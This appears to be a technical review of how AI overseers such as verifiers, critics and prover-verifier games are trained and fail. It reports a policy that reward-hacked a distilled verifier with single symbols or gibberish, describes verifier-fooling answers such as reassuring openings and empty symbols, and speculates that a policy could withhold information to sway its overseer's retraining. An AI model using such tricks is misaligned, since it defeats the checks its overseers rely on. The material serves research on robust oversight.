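Suppose half of the answers are right, and verifiers A, B and C each pass 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, any two of them would both pass 36%. In fact A and B both pass 42%, A and C 39%, and B and C 38%, so the differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. Combining the three equations gives

d² for A = (0.06 × 0.03) / (0.02 × 0.25) = 0.36

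so d is 0.6 for A. Since A passes 60% of answers overall, it must pass 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The three looked identical by their pass rates, but A is clearly the best. The only labels needed are those for estimating p, and Weaver uses labels on 1% of the questions for this.

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
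|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The independence assumption is a weak point. Verifiers with a shared blind spot agree more often than independent ones would, and the calculation treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Running 33 verifiers also takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon's group distilled them into one student model with about 400 million parameters, which learned to predict Weaver's estimate of the chance that an answer is right. For 100 answers to one question, the total compute fell from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), a saving of about 97%. The paper's headline saving of 99.97% excludes the compute used to write the answers.

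The student kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, but only after training on 80% of the benchmark it was tested on. With that much training, it reached 71.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 73.2% for the full system. After training on 5% of the benchmark, it reached 42.6%, no better than taking the first answer. A developer should therefore expect to run the full pool on many examples of each new kind of task before the student can replace the pool.

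Weaver is also only weak evidence about overseers that start out less capable than the model they oversee, because its largest verifiers were about as big as the model they judged. When the generator and all the verifiers were limited to at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver raised accuracy from 47.2% to 70.0%, but a perfect verifier would have reached 97.4%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver only to choose among finished answers. They did not train a policy on its scores, which they left to future work.

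### When no teacher is stronger than the policy

Even if the policy is the strongest model available, a developer can get better judgements by using more computation for each one. A slow overseer judges every answer many times, and a fast student model learns to give the combined verdict immediately.

Repeated attempts help only if their errors differ. Tang and colleagues combined 64 critiques of each solution, which improved their critique model's performance on AIME 2025 by up to 4%. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used their best single judge to pick answers on GPQA, accuracy was 61.1%. Asking that judge five times with different prompts lowered accuracy to 57.2%, whereas combining the five most accurate judges raised it to 65.2%. Choosing those five required knowing the correct answers, but the comparison suggests that a developer should add different models before adding more attempts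 from the same one.

The policy can also be the teacher, but it may pass on its own misconceptions. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by not letting the policy decide which of its criteria count. The policy writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding repeated work, and a separate verifier checks which solutions meet them. A criterion counts only if, across several attempts at the same problem, meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the right answer.

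With these extra rewards, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 37.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.8% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. On AIME 2025, the scores were 33.3% and 32.5%, respectively. The method still depended on a stronger teacher, because both the verifier and the policy had first learned from the outputs of a larger model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking.

Known answers can replace a stronger teacher more completely. To produce their automatic labels, Yang and colleagues used a common method in which a model repeatedly tries to finish the solution from each step. Their model had 7 billion parameters and was no larger than the student. They required more than half of the attempts from each step before the first error to succeed, rather than just one, and every attempt from the error onwards to fail. The method needs only the final answer to each problem, not human labels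 for the steps. DeepSeekMath-V2 automates labelling even for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

On tasks with no known answers, tests or other outside checks, distillation mainly reproduces the judgement of existing models at lower cost. Using a varied pool of models may improve that judgement somewhat, but nothing in the process reveals the mistakes that all of them make.

### Why a good test score is not enough

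Developers usually test a distilled overseer on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps changing its answers to get more reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) shows how misleading the fixed test can be. In the paper, a policy with 7 billion parameters learned mathematics by GRPO, and a simple program compared its answers with known ones. The program almost never passed a wrong answer, but programs of this kind rejected about 14% of right ones, for example because the policy had written 45° instead of π/4. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters therefore rechecked every answer the program rejected.

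To improve this verifier, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 problems. The verifier then judged each of the same answers eight times and trained on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test of answers that the program had rejected, the trained verifier recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it passed were right, up from 68%.

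The policy then trained against the verifier. After about 450 steps the reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier marked as correct.

| Source of the reward | Policy's best score, first mathematics dataset | Second mathematics dataset | Science dataset |
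|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Program and untrained verifier | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Program and trained verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Training made the verifier more accurate on the test but less useful as a source of reward. On the science dataset, the policy finished slightly below the 36.4 it scored before any training.

Huang and colleagues then tried to fool several verifiers directly, with 471 problems and 13 kinds of nonsense answer. The table compares two of these with the fixed test. A reassuring opening is a phrase claiming that the answer is correct.

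| Verifier | Right answers recognised | Passes that were deserved | Fooled by a reassuring opening | Fooled by an empty symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, untrained | 49% | 68% | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| The same verifier, trained | 62% | 73% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion | 86% | 90% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 78% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

General-Verifier and xVerify come from other research groups and were both trained specially for this task. General-Verifier did slightly better on the fixed test but was far easier to fool, probably because xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the others write out their reasoning first. A misleading answer can steer that reasoning. When a policy trained with xVerify as the second check, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores. Distillation therefore does not have to make a verifier easy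 to fool. But xVerify only has to compare an answer with a known one, and a verifier without a known answer may need to reason to reach a good verdict.

Larger verifiers were usually harder to fool. An explanation attached to a wrong answer never fooled the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B, but it fooled the mathematics version of the same size 37.8% of the time.

A training run without reward hacking doesn't prove that the overseer is safe. The untrained verifier accepted an empty symbol almost a quarter of the time, yet the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness, in which case a more capable policy might. Before relying on a distilled overseer, a developer should test it on nonsense answers as well as measure its accuracy. During training, the developer can compare the overseer's rewards with those from a more reliable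 judge on a sample of 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, as Huang's group did.

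## Training the overseer first and faster

An overseer trained on other models' judgements has not yet been trained on outputs from the policy it will oversee, and one trained without those judgements has to learn how to oversee entirely from the policy's outputs. In both cases, the developer has to decide how long to train the overseer alone and how fast it should learn once the policy starts changing.

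The most exact measurements come from value critics, which predict the reward a policy will get. Each finished attempt gives the actual reward, so labeling requires only the compute to run the attempt, and researchers can compare several kinds of warm-up. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) provide older evidence, although their best-known difficulty is that the discriminator, which acts as the overseer, becomes too strong for the generator to learn from.

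### How a bad forecast disturbs the policy

GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, needs only one answer per prompt because a value critic supplies the comparison. In its simplest form,

advantage = reward − critic's forecast

PPO therefore reinforces a right answer more strongly on a prompt where the critic predicted the policy would fail. The critic can also update its prediction after every token, which lets PPO treat the good and bad parts of one answer differently.

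Explained variance measures how good the forecasts are:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (reward − forecast) / variance of reward

Suppose a policy answers four prompts and gets two right.

| Prompt | Reward | Trained critic's forecast | Advantage | Untrained critic's forecast | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | −1 |
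| Fourth | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 |

The rewards have a variance of 0.25. The trained critic's errors have a variance of 0.1, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. The untrained critic's errors have a variance of 1, so it scores −3, which is worse than the 0 that a critic would score by always forecasting the average reward. The untrained critic's forecasts push the policy away from a right answer on the first prompt and towards a wrong one on the fourth.

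With enough attempts, these errors cancel out. A wrong answer to the first prompt would have had an advantage of −2, so the policy would still move away from wrong answers faster than from right ones. But a training run makes only a few attempts at each prompt, so the updates are mostly noise. The cold-started critic in *T1* began at −33.6, meaning its errors had 34.6 times the variance of the rewards it was forecasting.

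*EVPO* derives the point at which a critic becomes worth having. Some of the variation in reward comes from real differences between situations, such as easy and hard prompts. Call this the signal, and call the rest luck. If the critic's error is the variance of its forecast around the true expected reward, then

explained variance = (signal − critic's error) / (signal + luck)

The score is positive only when the critic's error is smaller than the signal, which is also when the critic is a better baseline than the average reward. If luck affects the reward, even a perfect critic scores below 1. With a signal of 0.05 and luck of 0.2, for example, the best possible score is 0.2. A score of zero therefore means on every task that the critic is no better than the average reward, but a score of 0.3 on one task may reflect a better critic than 0.7 on another.

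### Waiting until the critic is useful

*EVPO* tested this on small language models that played two grid games, Sokoban (pushing a box onto a target) and FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole). In Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps. During that time, the policy's updates were unusually large and its success rate was low and unstable.

That could be a coincidence, since everything is worse early in training. The researchers therefore took a fully trained FrozenLake critic, whose forecasts had an average size of about 0.5, and added random noise to them with standard deviations of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The policy did worse with each increase and collapsed at the highest level, so bad forecasts were enough to ruin a policy that had already learned the game.

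They also tried two ways of protecting the policy at the start. One was the 200-step warm-up with the policy frozen. The other let the policy learn from the first step, but used the average reward in place of the critic's forecasts for the first 50 steps in Sokoban and 25 in FrozenLake, while the critic trained. Both made learning faster and steadier, though each comparison seems to rest on a single run. The policy therefore does not have to wait for the critic if it has another signal to learn from.

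The full method makes this choice for every batch, using the critic when its explained variance is above zero and the average reward otherwise. It succeeded in 60.4% of Sokoban games, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. The margin was smaller on a test of only 32 mathematics problems, where it scored 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. Raising or lowering the threshold by 0.1 or 0.2 made the results worse. On FrozenLake, the critic became less reliable again around step 80, when the policy's progress stalled, so one successful check at the end of a warm-up does not guarantee a good critic for the rest of the run.

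A critic takes memory and compute, so many developers use GRPO to avoid using one. The extra memory and compute can be worthwhile when answers are long. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with one answer per prompt. With a critic, the model's average score on seven benchmarks reached 80.9. Two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. Across their experiments, each step took 27% to 40% longer with the critic than with a version of GRPO.

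### When the critic acts as a judge

The effect of warm-up on accuracy is clearest in work by Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with the help of a search tool. Their method, CARL, divides each attempt into segments, such as writing a search query, extracting facts from the results and giving the final answer. The critic forecasts the chance of success at each boundary, and

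advantage of a segment = forecast after it − forecast before it

except that the last segment uses the actual reward in place of the later forecast. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.7 after a good search, and falls to 0.4 because the model leaves out the important fact. The final answer is wrong. The search then gets an advantage of 0.4, the extraction −0.3 and the answer −0.4. An ordinary method might have penalised all three because the attempt failed.

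CARL's critic provides a baseline, and its forecasts also determine whether a search is rated good or bad. A systematic error in those forecasts therefore does not cancel out, and it trains the policy toward the wrong behavior. Of these critics, CARL's is the closest to an overseer that judges.

Kumar and colleagues compared three ways to start training the critic: no warm-up, warm-up on randomly drawn attempts, and warm-up on a curated set. They measured calibration error, the average difference between the forecast chance of success and the actual success rate. If the policy succeeds on half of the questions for which the critic forecast 70%, the error for that group is 0.2. They also tried all three with Search-R1, an earlier PPO method that does not score each segment separately. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts.

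| Critic's warm-up | Calibration error, 7B model | CARL, 7B | CARL, 3B | Search-R1, 7B | Search-R1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 39.2% | 28.8% | 37.5% | 28.5% |
| Random attempts | 0.137 | 43.8% | 34.7% | 40.5% | 29.6% |
| Curated attempts | 0.043 | 47.9% | 40.4% | 42.8% | 30.2% |

Curated warm-up added 8.7 points to CARL at the larger size and 11.6 at the smaller, compared with 5.3 and 1.7 for Search-R1. Most of the cold-start figures come from single runs, but Kumar and colleagues repeated the smaller CARL experiment with three random seeds. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 39.8% without warm-up, 43.6% with random attempts and 48.0% with curated ones.

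Warm-up probably mattered more for CARL because CARL relies more on the critic. Keeping the curated warm-up but scoring each segment against the final result instead of the next forecast lowered the smaller model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 40.4% to 31.2%, close to Search-R1's. Shared weights may also contribute, because CARL's critic is a small network on top of the policy network, and without warm-up it sends random updates into the weights that the policy uses to answer.

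To build the curated set, the researchers first asked the untrained model 16,000 questions, five times each and without tools, and separated the questions it could sometimes answer from those it always got wrong. They then collected a total of 32,000 attempts at both kinds, with and without tools, so that the set included cases where a search was necessary and cases where it was wasteful. The proportions mattered little. Raising the share of easy questions from 35% to 75% reduced performance by about 1.2 points on average, and lowering the share to 25% reduced it by 0.2.

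Kumar and colleagues did not fix the length of the warm-up in advance. They checked the critic every 25 steps and stopped at the first checkpoint from step 1,800 onwards that met three conditions on held-out questions:

- It gave an easy question a higher forecast than a hard one at least 70% of the time.
- Its forecast moved in the right direction after a search at least 60% of the time.
- Its explained variance was at least 0.45.

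All six of their models passed by step 2,400. The first condition is lenient, because the critic trained on random attempts scored 72% and still led to a much weaker policy. The critic ranked questions in roughly the right order, but its forecasts stayed too close to the average.

The warm-up used about as much compute as the main training run. For the larger model, the warm-up took around 420 GPU-hours, 300 of them for attempts with tools, and the main run took around 400.

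### Whose outputs to learn from

A critic's forecasts apply to a particular policy, since one policy may fail on a prompt where another usually succeeds. The obvious way to warm up the critic is therefore to train it on the policy's own attempts.

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, followed this rule on 15 simulated robotics tasks. They first trained a policy to copy an expert. Because the copy was not as good as the expert, they trained the critic on the results of the copy's own attempts at the tasks, then continued with PPO. Without a warm-up for the critic, the policies for two walking robots fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps of practice. An untrained critic can therefore undo what a good policy has learned. The warm-up reduced this damage on some tasks.

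On average, policies with a trained critic needed 30.9% less practice to reach a target score, even counting the attempts used for the warm-up. The benefit levelled off after a moderate number of attempts. The warm-up did not help on three tasks, two of which involved a humanoid robot whose observations were far more complex than most. Kernbach and colleagues could not explain the exceptions.

A critic trained only on the policy's initial attempts can become inaccurate as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0% of their initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for the policy after 1,600 steps. A critic that has seen only the initial policy's answers can learn to predict that very long answers are incorrect, and this prediction will be wrong once the policy learns to reason at length.

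Shen and colleagues therefore trained one critic on answers from policies of different strengths, collected during earlier experiments, and another on the initial policy's answers alone. The first made better forecasts early in the run, but the second caught up as it learned from new answers. After 1,600 steps, the policies trained with the first and second critics averaged 80.78 and 79.86, respectively, on the seven benchmarks. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because the first critic also had five times as many answers and almost ten times as many tokens to learn from, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between runs.

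*T1* trained a policy and a critic together on about 14,600 command-line tasks in a separate run, then discarded the policy and kept the critic for the main run. That run used other tasks and a different reward, but the critic adjusted after only two further rounds of attempts, and its explained variance was positive from the start. Since the critic had learned alongside an improving policy, it had presumably been trained on both weak and stronger work.

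An even more general approach is to train one critic for many policies and never update it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, trained such a critic on scored answers from several models. To adapt its forecasts to each policy, the critic also takes samples of that policy's other answers as input. The researchers argue that when all rewards come from a fixed reward model, training a critic during the run adds no new information. Freezing the critic reduced training time by 30% to 45%, and the policies matched or beat those from standard methods on chat benchmarks. But this critic also replaces the reward model, so if it overrates some answers, the policy learns to write them and no separate reward corrects it.

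### An apparent counterexample

A 2023 experiment seems to show that a critic's initial weights hardly matter. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with PPO against a reward model, starting the critic either from the reward model's weights or from the chat model's weights with a new output layer. The two versions converged to similar results and differed only in stability early in training.

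This comparison was about starting weights. Both critics began as capable language models and could learn to forecast during the run. When the same researchers trained the critic alone before the policy's first update, training became more stable, and they recommended doing so as standard practice. Their results agree with the later ones that warm-up helps, though they report steadier training, not the large gains in accuracy that Kumar and colleagues found.

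The type of reward may explain the remaining difference. A reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a mediocre answer provides some information. Kumar and colleagues gave a single 0 or 1 at the end of an attempt with several steps, so the critic had to work out which steps went right or wrong. *EVPO* warns that its findings about sparse rewards might not hold for learned reward models. The 2023 experiment also kept the critic's weights separate from the policy's, so a bad critic could not damage the policy directly. None of these experiments varied only the type of reward, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

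### Learning faster than the policy

After the warm-up, the critic has to keep up with a policy that changes at every step. The usual solution is to give the critic a higher learning rate. The theory behind this is two-time-scale training. In 1999, Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis proved that a class of such algorithms converges if both learning rates shrink over time and

policy's learning rate / critic's learning rate → 0

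The policy then changes so slowly compared with the critic that the critic can come close to the best forecast for the current policy before that policy changes much. Language-model training uses fixed ratios and far larger networks than the proof covers, so the theorem is a reason to try a faster critic but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

| Work | Task | Critic's learning rate as a multiple of the policy's |
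|---|---|---|
| *EVPO* | Sokoban | 2.5 |
| *EVPO* | Mathematics | 5 |
| *EVPO* | FrozenLake and online shopping | 10 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Questions with a search tool | 5, for the critic's own layers |
| Shen and colleagues | Reasoning problems | 5, with two passes over each batch to the policy's one |
| *T1* | Command-line tasks | 15 |

*EVPO* tuned its learning rates separately for each task, but of these works only *T1* reports results for other multiples. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, used to find good settings, raising the multiple from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, and a multiple of 30 shortened the warm-up further. The policy's reward did not improve in any of these runs.

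*T1* concludes that the rewards were the obstacle. If a policy fails nearly every hard task, almost all of its rewards are 0. A critic can predict those zeros very accurately without helping the policy learn which failed attempts came close. In the main run, the policy was rewarded for each automatic test its work passed, so partial progress counted. Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts rewards, so a developer needs a separate measure of whether the policy is improving.

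A new output layer can also slow the critic's learning. Developers often build a critic by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. In Shen and colleagues' critic, this layer had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the first ten updates. A common safeguard shrinks any update above a certain size. It shrank 99.7% of the critic's updates, including the much smaller changes to the rest of the network. Raising the limit tenfold reduced this share to 12.5%, but the critic's final error was about the same. Starting the new layer with smaller weights helped more, cutting the early error from 0.72 to 0.45. An overseer with a new scoring layer could have the same problem.

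### The opposite problem in GANs

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. The discriminator sees an equal mix of real samples and the generator's fakes, and it estimates the chance D that a given sample is real. For any sample x, the best possible estimate is

D(x) = frequency of x among real samples / (frequency among real samples + frequency among fakes)

If a kind of image is three times as common among real images as among fakes, the best discriminator gives it a 75% chance of being real. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, the best discriminator gives every image a 50% chance.

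Early in training, the fakes look nothing like real images, so a good discriminator gives each one a probability of being real, D, that is close to zero. The generator then gets little guidance, although this is when it needs it most. In the original version, the generator tries to lower log(1 − D), whose slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is −D. Other things being equal, a fake with a 40% chance of being real therefore sends back a signal 400 times as strong as one with a 0.1% chance.

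In 2017, Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou froze partly trained generators and trained new discriminators against them. In one case, the gradient (the signal used to update the generator) shrank by about five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates.

Changing how the discriminator's verdicts reach the generator is a better solution than holding the discriminator back. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator should instead raise log D, whose slope is 1 − D and so stays strong when the discriminator is confident. The Wasserstein GAN (2017) replaced the probability with an unbounded score. Its signal does not fade as the discriminator improves, so the discriminator could receive five updates for every generator update. The published code raised this to 100 for each of the first 25 generator updates, which amounts to a warm-up. Goodfellow's group had also allowed for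 several discriminator updates per generator update, but used one in their experiments to save compute.

Martin Heusel and colleagues applied two-time-scale training to GANs in the same year. They proved that, under certain assumptions, two networks trained with separate learning rates settle at a point where a small change to either one alone would not improve its performance. SAGAN, a later image generator, used a learning rate four times as high for the discriminator as for the generator.

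Text GANs are closer to the training of language models. A generator that picks words cannot receive a gradient through its choices, so SeqGAN, which Lantao Yu and colleagues published in 2017, used the discriminator's estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning. Training went in this order:

1. Train the generator to imitate real text.
2. Train the discriminator to tell real text from the generator's samples.
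3. Update the two by turns.

The generator was trained first because a discriminator can reject random words without learning anything about good writing. Today's policies can also write from the start, so the overseer has to catch up, as ELECTRA's discriminator had to when it began training with a fully trained generator.

Yu and colleagues also found that progress became unstable when the discriminator fell behind. If they updated the generator many times between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator began to give misleading rewards because it had not had enough training on the newer samples. This result is more relevant to a weak overseer than the vanishing gradients are.

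### What carries over to an overseer that judges

A cold start should do more harm in a judge than in an ordinary value critic, because the judge's verdicts are the reward. A critic's errors make the policy's updates noisy, but the policy still learns from the true reward. Before any practice, the smallest model tested by Chen and colleagues gave the right verdict 45.6% of the time. If half of the solutions it judged were right, it passed right solutions about 9 percentage points less often than wrong ones. Under the condition Rad and colleagues derived, a policy trained on those verdicts would get worse.

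A judge is less likely than a discriminator to be too good to learn from. A perfect discriminator rejects everything the generator makes, because all of it is fake, but a perfect judge passes the policy's right answers, so the policy can learn as long as it sometimes succeeds. If it never succeeds, every answer gets a 0, and the remedy is easier tasks or partial credit rather than a less accurate judge, which would only add undeserved rewards.

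None of the warm-up lengths is a useful default. *EVPO* used 200 steps and Kumar and colleagues used about 2,000, on different tasks and with different amounts of data per step. It makes more sense to copy the requirement that the overseer pass a test before the policy starts to learn from it. For a verifier, the natural test is whether it accepts right answers clearly more often than wrong ones.

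That test needs answers already labeled right or wrong, and a small sample can mislead. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, chance can move the measured difference between their pass rates by about 14 points in either direction. A verifier that shows a 10-point difference might therefore be useless, but a 30-point difference almost certainly means it can at least partly tell right answers from wrong ones. The developer should repeat the test for each kind of task and include answers written to fool the verifier.

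The policy may be able to train during the warm-up. *EVPO*'s second method used the average reward in place of the critic until the critic was ready. Ground truth could similarly stand in for a judge while the policy trains on tasks with tests or known answers. Those tasks would also supply labels for the judge, which would take over on other tasks only after passing its own test on them. No experiment above tried this with a judge.

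It makes sense to build the warm-up mainly from the policy's own answers, but these won't cover everything the judge will see later. Shen and colleagues' critic had seen too few long, correct answers. A judge is more likely to have seen too few convincing wrong answers, because weak policies seldom write them. Zhou and colleagues found that false acceptances jumped with a stronger generator, which suggests how much harm this gap could do. Answers from other strong models or from later stages of earlier runs can fill some of the gap. If the policy is already the strongest model available, nobody has examples of the mistakes it will make after further training, so the warm-up can't include them.

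The learning-rate multiples used for critics carry over least well to judges. A critic gets a new label from every attempt, so a higher rate helps it use information it already has, but a judge usually gets labels for only a few outputs. If a policy writes 4,000 answers between updates and experts check 40 of them, the judge gets labels for 1% of the new answers at any learning rate, and a very high rate mainly makes it overfit to those 40.

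A fast-changing judge can also make the reward inconsistent, so that an answer rewarded in one batch earns nothing in the next. A critic does not cause this problem, because updating its forecasts does not change the reward. The developer can get much of the benefit of a faster overseer by slowing the policy instead, with smaller or fewer updates for each new batch of labels. This makes the run longer, but it gives the judge more labelled examples of the policy's current behaviour before that behaviour changes again.

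## Deciding which side commits first

When a judge and a policy learn at the same time, each has to respond to an opponent that keeps changing. The developer can avoid this by having one side commit first, so that the other trains against something fixed. The order matters because the side that commits first has to plan for the other's response, just as an examiner who publishes the marking scheme before the exam needs one that still works after the students have studied it.

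### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies the order of commitment in a simple game. A powerful but untrusted network, the prover, sends a message to a weaker but trusted one, the verifier, which then answers a yes-or-no question. The prover corresponds to the policy and the verifier to the overseer. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong.

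Suppose the question is whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. The verifier can do one division but can't search for divisors. A good rule is to say "yes" only if the prover sends such a divisor and the division leaves no remainder. This rule has the two properties that Anil and colleagues want:

- **Completeness:** when the right answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier. Every composite number has a divisor to send.
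- **Soundness:** when the right answer is "no", no prover can. A prime number has no such divisor, so every message fails.

A sound verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero against every possible policy, including one trained to fool it. This is a much stronger requirement than a low false acceptance rate on a fixed test.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If everyone in a country drives on the left, no single driver gains by moving to the right. Everyone driving on the right is also a Nash equilibrium, so a game can have several.

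In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) makes its best response. The leader takes that response into account. For example, a city that sets parking fines has to consider where drivers will park once they know the fines.

In the prover-verifier game, a player's strategy is its network's weights, which determine how it handles every problem it might see. The outcome therefore also depends on whether a player commits to its strategy before or after seeing the problem and its correct answer. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders.

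| Order of events | Are the equilibria sound and complete? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | None |
| Both players at once, then the problem | Some are | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
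| Problem, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, then both players at once | No | Trivial verifier |

### Why the verifier should lead

If the verifier commits to the division rule, the prover's best response is to send a divisor whenever one exists. The verifier then makes no mistakes, and neither side has a reason to change.

Conversely, any rule the verifier commits to in equilibrium must be sound and complete. If the rule is unsound, some message gets a prime accepted, and the prover will find that message because it moves second. If the rule is incomplete, the verifier rejects some composite number whatever the prover sends. Either way, the verifier would have done better with the division rule. This proof assumes that a sound and complete rule exists and that the verifier can follow it.

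If the prover leads, it does best by telling the verifier nothing. Its loss, which it tries to minimise, is

prover's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to "yes")

Suppose that half of the numbers are composite, and that the verifier's probability that a number is composite always stays between 1% and 99%. If the prover commits to sending a divisor whenever there is one, the verifier learns to give composites 99% and primes 1%. The prover's loss is then 0.01 on composites and 4.6 on primes, or 2.3 on average. If the prover instead always sends the number 1, the verifier can't tell composites from primes and gives every number 50%, so the prover's loss falls to 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure flood-the-zone, after the tactic of flooding the news with disinformation.

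The average probability of "yes" is 50% in both cases. The useless message gives the prover a higher average reward because the logarithm penalizes a confident "no" so heavily. If the reward were the probability of "yes" itself, both strategies would earn the same average reward, so the prover would still have no incentive to be informative.

When both players commit at once, the division rule is an equilibrium, but so is the outcome where the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores every message. Neither player can fix this coordination problem alone, because the verifier gains nothing by reading nonsense and the prover gains nothing by writing proofs that nobody reads.

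The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule. If the problem is 91, which is 7 × 13, the rule "always say yes" gives the right answer without checking anything. In practice, a verifier that has memorised the answers to its training problems could also answer them correctly without checking.

### Finding the equilibrium by training

Even if a good equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Anil and colleagues analysed a very small version of the game in which the verifier learns much faster than the prover. The prover learns to send honest messages if each of its updates treats the verifier as fixed, but useless ones if the updates take into account how the verifier will respond. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the verifier as fixed. But a policy that could reason about how its outputs will be used to retrain the overseer might have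 a reason to withhold information.

They also trained small networks on two tasks. In one, a 10-by-10 image contained a red or blue plus sign, and the verifier could examine only part of the image. The prover told it where to look and always argued for blue. When the plus was blue, the prover learned to send its location. When the plus was red, the prover sent the location of whatever looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to reject it.

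High accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to recognise a habit of this prover instead of checking its claims. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by continuing to train the prover against it and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier accepted almost no false claims under either attack, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. For the plus-sign task, the researchers reported the best of four runs, at its best checkpoint, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

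Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the standard way to find a Stackelberg equilibrium is to update the follower faster than the leader, so here the prover should update faster than the verifier. The usual advice for value critics is the opposite because they are followers. A leading verifier needs a rule that still works after the policy has adapted to it. A developer can give each side enough time by training in rounds, first training the verifier until it is ready, then freezing its weights while the policy searches for weaknesses.

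### Verifiers that make mistakes

The proof by Anil and colleagues requires a rule that never accepts a false claim, and real overseers make mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day use a weaker standard, under which a proof system is valid if

highest rejection rate for a true claim + highest acceptance rate for a false claim < 1

where the second rate has to hold for any prover. In other words, the verifier must accept every true claim more often than any false one. This is a worst-case version of the condition that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO, which compares average pass rates for right and wrong answers.

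Under this standard, having the verifier commit first is no longer enough. In a counterexample by Hammond and Adam-Day, one true claim is so common that the verifier minimises its average loss by accepting almost everything, even though a valid rule exists. Equilibria again match valid proof systems if both players are scored on the verifier's worst problem instead of its average. But a finite sample may not contain the worst problem, and the exact method for finding the equilibrium takes too much computation for large networks.

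They also let the verifier ask questions, which in theory allows it to check much harder claims than it could from a single message. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini verifiers judged whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the protocols that allowed questions improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

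Some of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. The original training method kept only the examples the verifier had judged correctly, which made an already cautious lone verifier even more cautious. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true label, its accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' accuracy changed little.

### A game in which the prover leads

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the prover commit first, to stop dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

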